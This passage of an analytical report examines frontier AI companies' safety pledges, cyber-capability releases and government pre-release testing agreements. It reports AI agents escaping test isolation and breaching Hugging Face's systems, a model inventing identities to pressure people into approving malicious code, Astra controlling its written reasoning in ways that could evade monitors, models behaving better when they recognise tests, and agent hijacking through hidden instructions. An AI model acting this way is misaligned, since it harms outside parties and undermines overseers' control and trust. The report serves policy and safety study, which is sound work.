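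Critics saw the change as a loss of both credibility and protection. Williams and Freund argue that breaking a clear promise to pause would have brought public scrutiny and perhaps regulation, whereas reporting that the risk is too high and then justifying release would not. They also argue that a company that believes in the collective-action problem should campaign harder for binding rules. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Rolls Back AI Safety Pledge* quotes Chris Painter, METR's policy director, as saying the change showed that Anthropic "believes it needs to shift into triage mode" because methods for assessing risk were not keeping up with AI capabilities.

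Williams and Freund were nevertheless fairly positive. They had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and they preferred an honest policy to a promise it would not keep. They also valued what the company added in exchange. It now publishes a roadmap of safety goals and, every three to six months, a Risk Report that must explain why it thinks the benefits of its models justify their risks. But Anthropic writes the reports itself, and it must obtain an outside review only if a report covers a highly capable model and leaves out important information, or if the trust that helps oversee the company asks for one.

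The new policy is hard to reconcile with the Seoul text. Anthropic explained its changes publicly, as it had promised, and in more detail than most companies. But the Seoul commitment not to deploy a model above the threshold contains no exception for a company whose rivals are less careful. Anthropic gave up part of an outcome, whereas the text allows companies to change how they meet the outcomes.

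### Clauses about rivals

Anthropic's old promise had always been conditional. A footnote in the first version allowed the company to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency" caused by a reckless rival. The second version allowed this if another developer had merely passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards.

OpenAI added a similar clause in April 2025, which lets it adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Google DeepMind has said that its measures may depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones.

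There is a reasonable case for these clauses. If anyone can already get dangerous help from an unguarded model, strict safeguards on an equally capable one prevent little harm and drive honest scientists to the unguarded product. But each company judges for itself whether a rival's model is equivalent. If one developer releases such a model with weak safeguards, a second could relax its own to compete, and a third could then cite both to justify doing the same. All three may have followed their frameworks, yet an attacker would have three models to choose from. Seoul signatories that never published a framework could start this process without breaking any threshold of their own.

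The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns against large-scale risks from AI, concluded in July 2026 that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause unilaterally. Under its current policy, however, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match a competitor's clearly better safeguard if it can do so at a similar cost, though it will not necessarily delay a release.

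### Google's late report on Gemini 2.5 Pro

In an August 2025 open letter organised by the campaign group PauseAI, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking the Seoul commitments. Google had opened Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public on 25 March 2025 without a report on its safety tests. It published a short model card about three weeks later and a more detailed one on 28 April. The signatories asked Google to commit to publishing its evaluations when it released a model.

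Google replied that it was keeping its public commitments, including those made in Seoul, and that Gemini 2.5 had gone through rigorous safety checks, some by outside testers. In the spring it had said that the March release was experimental and that it would publish the documentation when the model became generally available.

Both sides could find support in the commitments. Companies must assess a model before deploying it, and Google said it had done so. They must also be open about how they carry out the commitments, but the text sets no deadline and does not specify whether an "experimental" release counts as deployment. The parliamentarians had the better argument about the purpose of the pledge, since users can misuse a publicly available model whatever its label, and a report published a month later cannot help anyone decide whether to use it in the meantime. A law could settle the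 dispute by requiring companies to publish the report on the day the public first gets access.

### How outsiders monitor the frameworks

METR, which introduced the idea of these frameworks in 2023, collects them and compares their wording. Its *Published company policies* links to nine versions of Anthropic's policy, five of them from 2026, so readers can see exactly what changed. The comparison covers what companies have written, and METR says that including a document is not an endorsement of it. METR knows these frameworks well, but it is not a detached observer because it also offers to help companies draft them.

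The Future of Life Institute also grades companies. For its summer 2026 index, it collected evidence up to 3 June on 37 indicators in six areas, using public documents and a survey that five of the nine companies answered. Seven experts then graded each company in the areas they knew best, and could weigh the indicators as they saw fit. The institute averaged their grades on a scale from 0 for an F to 4 for an A.

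| Company | Overall score | Risk assessment | Safety framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C+ | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C+ | C |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | C- |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | F | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | F | D- |
| xAI | 0.65 | D- | D |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | F |
| Mistral AI | 0.33 | F | F |

Anthropic received the best grade for its framework because the policy is detailed on definitions, thresholds and outside review. In the same edition, one expert criticized how long the company's promises last, writing that its retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". The experts also objected that frameworks rarely contain measurable thresholds, that OpenAI's leaders can override their safety advisers, and that xAI has no procedure connecting a crossed threshold to a decision about release.

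Like the 2025 study of the White House pledge, the index depends on what companies choose to disclose. Some indicators also reflect the institute's own priorities. Companies gain credit for answering its survey and for endorsing a 2025 statement it organised, which called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is scientific agreement that it is safe. The large gap between the top three companies and the bottom three would probably remain with different indicators, but small differences between companies ranked next to each other might not.

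Neither method can show whether a safeguard is switched on. In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its biological weapons classifiers had been off for 133 million exchanges with contractors over 11 months (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic Risk Report*). It also downgraded a verdict from its February report. The failure was less dangerous than it would have been in the Claude app, because contractors are a smaller and better-known group than the public. But the classifiers are central to the ASL-3 protections that Anthropic had promised to maintain, and the public learned of the failure only because the company reported it.

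## Pledges on cyber misuse, tested by the models and incidents of 2026

Anthropic's biology classifiers hinder virologists and toxicologists, a fairly small group, but an equally strict block on cyber questions would hinder almost everyone who maintains software. Engineers often have to show that an attacker could exploit a flaw before anyone treats the repair as urgent, so an AI developer can't always tell whether a request comes from an engineer or an intruder.

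Developers also can't easily leave cyberattack skills out of a model, because those skills seem to come with the abilities that companies most want to sell, programming and autonomy. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) thinks they increasingly emerge as a by-product of improvements in both, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*.

Unlike people who prepare for pandemics, cyber defenders can often fix a flaw within days of finding it, and attackers then can't use it against anyone who has installed the update. If a developer gives defenders a strong model a few months early, they can reduce the harm that attackers would later do with similar models. Several of the promises below depend on this head start.

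### What companies promise

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two cyber thresholds. A model is "High" if it removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for instance by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. It is "Critical" if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out a novel attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal.

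OpenAI promises to have safeguards against misuse in place before it releases a model that reaches the High capability level in its framework. If a model reaches the Critical level, the company's duties begin during development. OpenAI wrote the framework for harm on a very large scale, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, so a ransomware attack on one hospital would fall far below that threshold.

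Google DeepMind's cyber threshold, like its biological one, depends on whether a model adds expected harm on a severe scale. Anthropic had no formal cyber threshold in the 2024 and 2025 versions of its policy. It promised to test whether its models could automate sophisticated attacks and to consider limiting access to those that could, but it did not commit to acting on any particular test result.

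Much of the everyday protection comes from monitoring accounts, because a series of requests can reveal intent that a single request would not. OpenAI says in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that it reviews accounts whose activity passes a set risk level, sometimes by hand, and may restrict, suspend or ban them. Repeated attempts to combine several exploits can count against a user. OpenAI calls this "a coarse tool" and accepts that it will flag some legitimate defenders.

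OpenAI and Anthropic also publish threat reports on misuse they have detected and stopped. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be working for the Chinese state had used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, against about 30 organisations and had broken into a few of them before Anthropic detected the campaign. The reports cover only cases that the companies detected and chose to publish, so they can't show how much misuse goes undetected.

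The newest promise is to reserve the strongest cyber capabilities for defenders whom the company has vetted.

### The restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it would not offer to the public. The company said the model had found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic gave access to partners in a programme called Project Glasswing, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and the Linux Foundation, and to about 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It expected other developers to have similar models before long, and wanted defenders to fix flaws before then.

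Independent tests by the UK's AI Security Institute supported the claim that Mythos Preview was unusually capable. The model succeeded on 73% of expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. It was also the first to finish the institute's simulated attack on a company network, which has 32 steps and would take a person an estimated 20 hours. It finished in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The network had no active defenders, so the result is weaker evidence of what the model could do against a company with a good security team.

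The defenders' head start was short. AISI soon found that GPT-5.5, which OpenAI offered to ordinary customers, was about as capable. A head start still helps if the partners use it to repair widely used software, because their fixes protect everyone who installs them. But Anthropic chose the partners itself, and most of those it named were large American companies. A hospital or small software project outside the programme had to wait for others to find and fix the flaws in its software.

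Anthropic said its safety policy had not required the restriction. To its credit, the company did more than it had promised, but it could have released the model widely without breaking a pledge. Other developers have since adopted similar limits. Patience (2026) notes in *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra* that by September both Anthropic and Google were restricting access to their most cyber-capable configurations.

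### The Hugging Face incident

On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face, the platform for sharing AI models, disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems, but it did not know whose agent it was. The company replaced the affected credentials, brought in forensic specialists and reported the attack to law enforcement, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). Five days later, OpenAI announced that its models were responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

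OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards to test their full ability to carry out cyberattacks. The models got around the controls that isolated them, then compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and parts of Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI wrote in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* that nobody had instructed the models to target Hugging Face.

The agents seem to have been looking for a way to pass the test. Fortune (2026) reports that they exchanged messages about needing more information to complete impossible tasks, and reasoned that an outside website might have it. The intrusion involved tens of thousands of automated actions over a weekend, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). In its technical report, OpenAI attributes most of the activity to an internal-only research model, although one of its commercial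 models, GPT-5.6 Sol, also took part.

OpenAI later found a "small number of cases" in which models had used publicly exposed credentials on services from companies other than Hugging Face, according to Axios' *OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing* (2026).

Accounts differ on the dates and on when OpenAI understood what had happened. Fortune says the hack began on 9 July. According to Gridinsoft's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Hugging Face*, Reuters dated the intrusion to 11–13 July and reported that OpenAI took several more days to connect it with its own agent. OpenAI told Reuters that the report contained "several inaccuracies" but did not identify them.

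OpenAI says it noticed the connection only when it contacted Hugging Face about credentials it had found in an internal investigation (Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026)). Hugging Face therefore had to contain the attack and warn its users without knowing the source. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said the company strongly believed that OpenAI had no malicious intent.

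### Misuse by people and harm by the model itself

None of the usual cyber pledges would have stopped this attack. OpenAI's own staff were running a legitimate test, so vetting customers would have excluded nobody, and there was no criminal's account to close. Most cyber pledges concern people who misuse a model, but the danger here was misalignment, in which a model acts against the intentions of its developers or users.

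Early pledges barely covered models that attack someone unprompted. The 2023 White House signatories agreed to examine a model's use of tools and its ability to copy itself, but did not say what they would do about such an attack. OpenAI's first framework, published that December, contained a single sentence on misalignment, according to ailabwatch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*.

In the 2025 version of its framework, OpenAI dealt with malicious users and misaligned models separately. For a model rated High in cyber, it promised safeguards against misalignment before any "large-scale internal deployment". OpenAI also warned that a model able to bypass sandboxes (isolated computing environments) and monitoring could undermine the company's ability to manage every other risk. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents got out of their test environment, and for a time the company did not know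 where they had gone.

Whether OpenAI broke this promise depends on the meaning of "large-scale internal deployment", which the framework doesn't define. OpenAI could say that a test is not a deployment, but that reading would leave a large gap in the promise, because a model is likely to be least restrained when its attack skills are being tested. OpenAI says its retrospective testing indicates that the safeguards on its commercial products would have prevented the incident. If so, it had adequate protections but wasn't using them where it needed them. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI also acknowledged that before the incident it had not monitored every training run and internal use in which models had tools.

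The same promise had already caused a dispute in February. The Midas Project accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model rated High in cyber, without the required misalignment safeguards. OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, but conceded that the wording was "ambiguous", according to Fortune (2026). It said the safeguards were required only if a model could also work independently for long periods. Both readings are possible, because the framework mentions such autonomy in its description of the risk but not in its list of requirements.

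Other developers had similar incidents that summer. Meta disclosed that a model in development had hacked an outside system after an independent testing company misconfigured the model's internet access, according to a news article republished by Rep. Lieu's office. The article also describes a test by AISI in which Anthropic's Mythos model invented online identities to pressure people into approving malicious code for an open-source project. Outside organisations ran both tests, so a pledge that covers only a developer's own premises would not have covered them.

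### The first "Critical" rating

On 7 August OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a forthcoming model that played no part in the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) said the company was pausing internal work on Astra that did not meet its new security requirements. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September. The company released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, less than four weeks after the first warning. The later GPT-6.2 Astra has the same rating.

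OpenAI based the rating partly on long tests in which its experts supervised Astra but were not allowed to give it ideas. Astra found previously unknown flaws in a widely used browser and compromised it after 29 hours. The experts then noticed that this copy lacked some of the browser's normal protections, and Astra needed another 12 hours to compromise the official version. Astra also took full control of a well-defended operating system within 12 hours.

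Irregular, an outside security company, found more mixed results. Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that neither model solved any challenge in the hardest category. OpenAI's definition requires success against "many" hardened systems, so the company could have argued for a lower rating, but it chose the higher one, which created more work for it.

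To prevent misuse, OpenAI trained Astra to resist jailbreaks and added stricter limits for accounts it considers risky. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The public can use the model, but its advanced cyber skills are available only to vetted users through a programme called Daybreak. Organisations apply for their teams, and individuals must verify their identity and turn on extra account security.

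Without this access, Astra completed 2.4% of requests for a working demonstration that a flaw is exploitable, compared with 92% at the access level called Daybreak Blue. An honest engineer who has not been vetted therefore loses nearly all of this help. Unlike Anthropic with Mythos Preview, OpenAI has made the model itself available to everyone, so a jailbreak that defeats the safeguards could give an attacker some of the help meant only for vetted defenders.

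OpenAI also had to guard against Astra's own actions. It encrypted copies of the model, tightened the isolation of research systems and extended a monitor that reads the model's reasoning and actions and can stop its work. In a simulation based on the Hugging Face incident, with safeguards off, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to break into surrounding systems in 56% of tests, while Astra did so in none.

That is encouraging, but OpenAI later added a warning to the system card that not observing failures does not establish reliability. Astra is also better at hiding its reasoning. When testers told both models to underperform and avoid detection, a monitor reading their reasoning caught nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's cases on one test and under 11% of Astra's. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not catch such behaviour reliably. The testers had ordered the deception, and Astra otherwise respected restrictions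 better than its predecessor. Still, OpenAI made monitoring its second line of defence against misalignment at the same time as its newest model became harder to monitor.

AISI's own tests, which OpenAI summarises in the system card, support the same conclusion. When told to control what appeared in its written reasoning, Astra complied in 93% of samples, against 48% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It could also solve much harder mathematics problems than earlier models without writing out any reasoning, which would leave nothing for a monitor to read. AISI concluded that these abilities could enable Astra to evade monitoring. But AISI had limited time, could not complete its tests of Astra working as an agent, and did not directly test whether the model evades monitors.

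### Whether OpenAI followed its framework

The table sets the main provisions of the April 2025 framework against what OpenAI did.

| Framework | OpenAI's conduct |
|---|---|
| Halt development of a Critical model until the company has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard | Paused work that fell short of new security rules, held back a large training run until 28 August, and continued smaller runs |
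| Expect to update the framework before any model reaches Critical | Was still rewriting the framework on 18 August |
| Sufficiently minimise the risk during development | Added isolation, encryption and monitoring |
| Sufficiently minimise the risk before release | Leaders judged the safeguards sufficient after advice from an internal safety group |
| Publish test results, reasons and safeguards for major releases | Published a detailed system card on the day of release |

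The release was consistent with the text, which allows OpenAI to release a Critical model if its leaders decide that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, as they did. This is a weak test. Ailabwatch complained about the High standard in 2025, saying that such wording could be applied to any level of danger.

OpenAI's conduct during development is harder to defend. The framework's wording is "halt further development", but the company only slowed down. It could argue that it merely suspected a Critical capability in August and had specified the stricter controls by the time it confirmed one. The framework does not require the Critical standard to be public, but without publication an outsider cannot tell whether OpenAI had one when it restarted the large run, four days before it confirmed the rating, or simply called the controls it had by then sufficient. The 2025 framework left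 the standard blank on the expectation that OpenAI would fill it in before it was needed, but the company does not appear to have published a revised version before the release.

The framework still had some effect. OpenAI delayed parts of its research and accepted monitoring that uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the models it monitors. The Hugging Face incident probably had as much effect, since OpenAI paused some training for two weeks after the attack, not after the Critical finding. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, also said that unreleased models were showing "various degrees of misalignment", according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

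No other developer had to slow down with it. Anthropic told Axios that its own guardrails prevented the kind of misaligned behaviour that might require such a pause. Anthropic may have been right, but each company was again assessing itself. In October OpenAI called on governments to require frontier developers to secure the systems they control. A law could build on the halt clause by requiring a company to file its Critical standard with a regulator before it continues training.

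## Pre-release testing agreements and the search for common test standards

OpenAI decided for itself that GPT-6 Astra was safe enough to release, but it let Britain's AISI test the model first. Neither AISI nor its American counterpart, CAISI, has a legal right to see a model before release, so both depend on agreements with the companies.

### How governments gained access

In June 2023 Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, announced that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic would give his government early or priority access to their models. Politico reported in April 2024 that most leading developers had still not let Britain's AI Safety Institute test a model before release, partly because they did not want to repeat the testing for every country. Two months later Anthropic said it had given the institute Claude 3.5 Sonnet before launch. The institute shared its results with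 its US counterpart under an agreement the two governments had signed that April.

The US institute announced its own agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic on 29 August 2024. The agreements gave it access to major new models "prior to and following their public release" (quoted in Congressional Research Service, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The report notes that they did not provide for public transparency about the tests and left out some frontier developers.

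MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* reports that the Trump administration kept the institute's testing role but renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. On 5 May 2026, CAISI, which is housed in the standards agency NIST, signed testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of leading unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI* reports that CAISI also renegotiated its two older agreements to reflect the new administration's priorities.

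Meta and Amazon were not among the five companies. CAISI can test an open-weight model without an agreement because anyone can download it. It did this with GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released on 16 June 2026. But testing after release is too late to keep a dangerous open-weight model out of circulation.

CAISI has been renamed again, and its current NIST page is titled *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. The page describes the center as the lead on unclassified evaluations, with a focus on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, and does not list child safety among them.

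### The June 2026 order

Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June, told agencies to design a voluntary framework within 60 days (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). Under the framework, a developer can ask the government whether a model in development is a "covered frontier model", give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days, and help choose the "trusted partners" that will get it early. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency, decides which models are covered, based only on their cyber capabilities as measured by a classified benchmark.

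The 30 days in the order come before release to the trusted partners, so the public may have to wait longer. They are a maximum, so a developer that gave the government only two days would still comply. The order explicitly does not authorise any mandatory licence or preclearance.

Lawyers and researchers found several gaps in the order. The government will share its assessments with developers only "as appropriate", and the law firm blog WSGR Data Advisor (2026) notes that the order sets no deadline for a response and gives developers little means of challenging a designation. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both sets the threshold and decides who has crossed it, so nobody outside the agency can catch its mistakes. The paper proposes using federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, as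 independent assessors because they have secure facilities and take no money from the developers whose models they would test. It acknowledges that another layer of review would take time.

It makes sense to keep the test questions secret, because a published set of hacking tasks would soon end up in training data and could show attackers what the government considers hardest to defend. The case for hiding the definition of a covered model or the procedure that companies agree to follow is much weaker.

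### The July talks and the unpublished framework

By early July the US government was negotiating with AI companies over how to release new models. *US in talks with AI companies over voluntary standards for new models* (Stan, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that the standards would set benchmarks and timelines and clarify who gets access in the United States and abroad. An announcement seemed possible within a week. At the end of the month, *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* (Hess, 2026) still listed the review process, the definition of a frontier model, and whether the framework was truly voluntary as open questions.

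On 3 August a White House official said the tests were final but did not immediately say what the government would measure or how it would report the results (Rozen, 2026, *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*). The White House then previewed the framework to selected technology companies but did not generally invite smaller and open-source developers. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) describes the September coalition letter as partly a protest against the advantage this gave the largest companies.

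Protect Democracy, a non-profit, requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August and then sued for it. On 30 October the government told the group that it was withholding everything it had found. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026), a blog post based on the government's index, counts 30 records totalling 60 pages. They include a seven-page document called "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the government refused despite an agreement the two sides reached in September.

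The July talks produced a framework, but outsiders cannot tell what a participating company has promised, and so cannot tell whether it has kept its word. The framework is the hardest of all the pledges since 2023 to use as a model for legislation.

The government can also act without a company's consent. In June, soon after Trump signed the order, his administration barred non-Americans from using Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, citing an unspecified national security concern. Anthropic had to suspend the models for all customers, according to ABC News' *AI executives gather at G7 as Europeans seek checks on American dominance* (2026). The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress consider how this affects companies' compliance. Developers may cooperate more readily with a government that can take their products off the market, or they may become more careful about what they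 let it find.

### What a testing agreement contains

NIST has publicly summarised CAISI's agreements, and the June order outlines the secret framework. Together, the summary and the order address five terms that matter in any such agreement.

| Term | CAISI agreements | June 2026 order |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Major new models, before and after release | Models above a classified cyber threshold |
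| Time for testing | No period announced | Up to 30 days before release to trusted partners |
| Safeguards | Often reduced or removed | Not specified |
| Who sees the results | CAISI and the developer; testers from other agencies may take part | The agencies; developers "as appropriate" |
| Power to delay release | None announced | None |

Developers often keep training a model until shortly before launch, so test findings from an early copy may not hold for the version the public gets. An agreement can deal with this by naming the exact version to be tested and requiring another test after any large change.

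A frequent complaint has been that testing gets too little time. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had cut the period for some safety tests from months to days. A person who had tested GPT-4 told the paper that some dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing. The 30 days in the June order would be long by recent standards if companies allowed the full period.

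Testers need the model both with and without its safeguards. They test it without safeguards to measure the capabilities an attacker would have after stealing the weights or finding a complete jailbreak, and with safeguards to measure how hard those capabilities are to reach. A developer that provides only the finished product will get a reassuring capability result that is valid only if the filters keep working.

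Results usually go to the developer first, which helps it fix problems before attackers learn of them, but the public may hear only the developer's summary. No announced agreement lets an institute delay a model's release. The institute can warn the developer, whose own safety framework may then require it to wait, but if that framework is vague, a bad result has no guaranteed consequence.

### Testing ChatGPT agent

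In September 2025, OpenAI published an unusually full account of its work with both institutes on its web-browsing ChatGPT agent. CAISI used early access to learn how the system was built, then attacked the released version. AISI had begun testing the safeguards against biological misuse in May. OpenAI gave it non-public details of those safeguards, models without the usual refusals, and the internal reasoning of the monitors that check for dangerous requests.

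CAISI found two previously unknown security flaws. At first they looked useless because other defences blocked them. The testers then combined them with agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads. The combined attack worked about half the time. It could have let an attacker control the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on websites the user had logged into.

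OpenAI says it fixed the flaws within one business day. AISI sent it more than a dozen reports on the biological safeguards, and OpenAI changed its software, enforcement rules and classifier training in response.

This is good evidence that outside testers find things a company misses, especially when they know how the system works. Neither flaw would have shown up in a test that only asked the model questions. But CAISI found them after launch, so customers were exposed for a time, and most of what the public knows comes from OpenAI. The institutes' first joint report, on an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, appeared in November 2024, four weeks after Anthropic released the model. It contains far more measurements than OpenAI's account but little about what Anthropic changed.

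### What a common standard must fix

Suppose OpenAI reports that its model solved 60% of a set of hacking challenges and Google reports 45% for its own model. Readers can't tell from these figures which model is more dangerous unless both companies have agreed on several details of the testing.

A fair comparison of two models requires the same tasks at the same difficulty, and neither model may have seen the answers in training. An agent with internet access can also look up the answers, and finding someone else's published solution is a common way to cheat. NIST's page lists a CAISI research blog post on cheating in agent evaluations.

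Testers also need to put similar effort into drawing out what each model can do. Better tools, more computing time or a few hours of expert prompting can turn a failure into a success. GPT-6 Astra took 29 hours to compromise a browser in OpenAI's tests, so a tester who stopped after 24 hours would have recorded a failure.

The number of **attempts** per task can change a result even more. In a hypothetical test of 100 tasks, Model A has a 20% chance of solving any task on each attempt, while Model B always solves the same 30 tasks and never solves the other 70. The tester counts a task as solved if at least one attempt succeeds.

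| Attempts per task | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 30% |
| 5 | 67% | 30% |
| 10 | 89% | 30% |

Model A has about an 11% chance of failing ten times in a row (0.8¹⁰), so it has about an 89% chance of succeeding at least once. Model B looks more capable than Model A with one attempt but far less capable with ten. The one-attempt score alone is not enough to work out the ten-attempt score, which also depends on whether a model succeeds occasionally on many tasks or reliably on a few.

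Whether to use the success rate per attempt or success within ten attempts depends on the threat. An attacker who can try again unnoticed needs only one success, so the result over ten attempts may be the better guide. The single-attempt rate is more relevant if the first failure would raise an alarm. In AISI's testing, Claude Mythos Preview completed a simulated network attack in three of ten tries, which could appear in one report as 30% and in another as a solved test. The same arithmetic applies to safeguards, since a filter that misses a dangerous request 1% of the time has about a 63% chance of letting at least one through in 100 independent attempts.

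The human comparison group needs a definition too. "Better than humans" could mean better than students with a search engine or specialists with their usual equipment, and a model may easily beat the students and lose to the specialists. Testers also have to say whether the people had as much time as the model and whether they had a financial incentive to do well.

Finally, a shared **reporting format** would list all these conditions, along with the margin of error, the model version and anything that went wrong. For example, when AISI reported in December 2026 that Astra had beaten its hardest network, it disclosed that a setup error had given the model extra starting access.

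### Who is writing the standards

The Frontier Model Forum has published papers on most of these points, starting with early best practices for safety evaluations in July 2024. Later papers include proposed reporting tiers for biological tests (March 2025), a technical report on third-party assessments (August 2025), and a brief on testing in several languages (July 2026). Multilingual testing is easy to overlook, but a safeguard that works in English may fail in another language. Because its members are the companies being tested, the Forum is good at finding methods they can use but is a doubtful choice for setting a pass mark.

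CAISI writes guidance and helps industry develop voluntary standards. In January 2026 it published draft advice on running automated benchmarks of language models. NIST has also drafted an outline for a more general standard on testing AI, and the Forum commented on it in September 2025. In a separate project, NIST is working with OpenMined, a non-profit that makes privacy software, on how to run evaluations when developers do not want to share their models and the owners of sensitive test data do not want to share the data. OpenMined's tools are meant to protect both during an evaluation, and NIST says the work will inform voluntary standards.

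AISI has concentrated on shared tools. In May 2024 it released its testing software, Inspect, for free so that other testers could run the same evaluation with the same settings. Later that year the British, American and Singaporean institutes all tested one of Meta's Llama models to see how differences in method affected the results. In October 2026 AISI issued technical guidance on gaps that appear while developers train and evaluate frontier models, according to *AISI outlines priorities to tackle frontier AI evaluation gaps* (Daws, 2026).

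International standards bodies work more slowly and write more general standards. ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, covers how an organisation manages its use of AI, but a company can meet it in full without checking whether its model helps people make weapons.

There is plenty of guidance, but no frontier developer has to follow it. In *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful*, Taylor (2026) argues for public, standardised testing tools and safety benchmarks that outsiders can interpret. Taylor, who set up CAISI and now runs an AI company, wrote this in August, the month the White House finished its classified tests. A government could combine the two approaches by publishing the method, the scoring rules and some sample tasks while keeping the real tasks secret.

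### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other

In the summer of 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own internal safety tests on each other's public models and published the results on 27 August. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Each company relaxed some of its external safeguards so they would not interrupt the other's tests.

Anthropic found that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were much more willing than Claude to cooperate with simulated misuse, including requests about drugs and biological weapons. The reasoning model o3 did better and in several respects behaved at least as well as Claude. Nearly all the models sometimes flattered users or went along with their delusions. OpenAI found that the Claude models were good at following the order of priority among instructions but did worse than o3 and o4-mini on OpenAI's jailbreak tests.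 On questions designed to provoke false statements, Claude declined to answer up to 70% of the time, while OpenAI's reasoning models answered more often and gave more wrong answers.

That last result shows why scoring rules matter. Claude ranks first if a test counts only false answers, but a model that declines most questions will do badly if the test counts correct ones. Neither scoring rule is obviously right.

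Both companies warned against treating the exercise as an exact comparison. Each knew its own models better and had developed its tests while working on those models. A company may also have trained its models to avoid the faults it tests for, which would make a rival's models look worse than they are. Still, each published unflattering findings about its own models, written by a competitor with a strong incentive to find faults.

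The arrangement depended on continued goodwill. Earlier that August, Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's ordinary access to Claude in a commercial dispute, although it said safety evaluations could continue. A law could require such access, or give it to a neutral tester so that competitors would not have to rely on each other.

### Models that notice the test

All of these tests assume that a model behaves the same way when tested as it does in use. In 2025 Needham and colleagues gave leading models transcripts from both evaluations and real use and asked them to tell which were which. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, rated a random evaluation transcript as more likely to be a test than a random real one about 83% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, and the human comparison group reached 92%.

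There is some evidence that models behave differently when they recognise a test. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, about 13% of the transcripts from one automated audit included remarks by the model about being tested. When the company's researchers suppressed the internal activity they associated with this awareness, the model misbehaved more in some tests. That same month, Apollo Research and OpenAI reported that special training had cut o3's rate of covert rule-breaking from 13% to 0.4%. But the trained model also mentioned being tested more often, and the researchers found that recognising a test itself reduced the misbehaviour. Part of the improvement may therefore disappear when the model is not being tested.

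Testers can build more realistic scenarios, reuse real conversations with users' details removed, or look inside the model, as Anthropic did. Companies can also monitor models after release, when there is no test to notice. Each of these helps, but scenarios must become more realistic as models get better at spotting their flaws, and awareness that a model never puts into words is harder to detect. AISI's finding that Astra can control its written reasoning suggests that detecting such awareness will be even harder.

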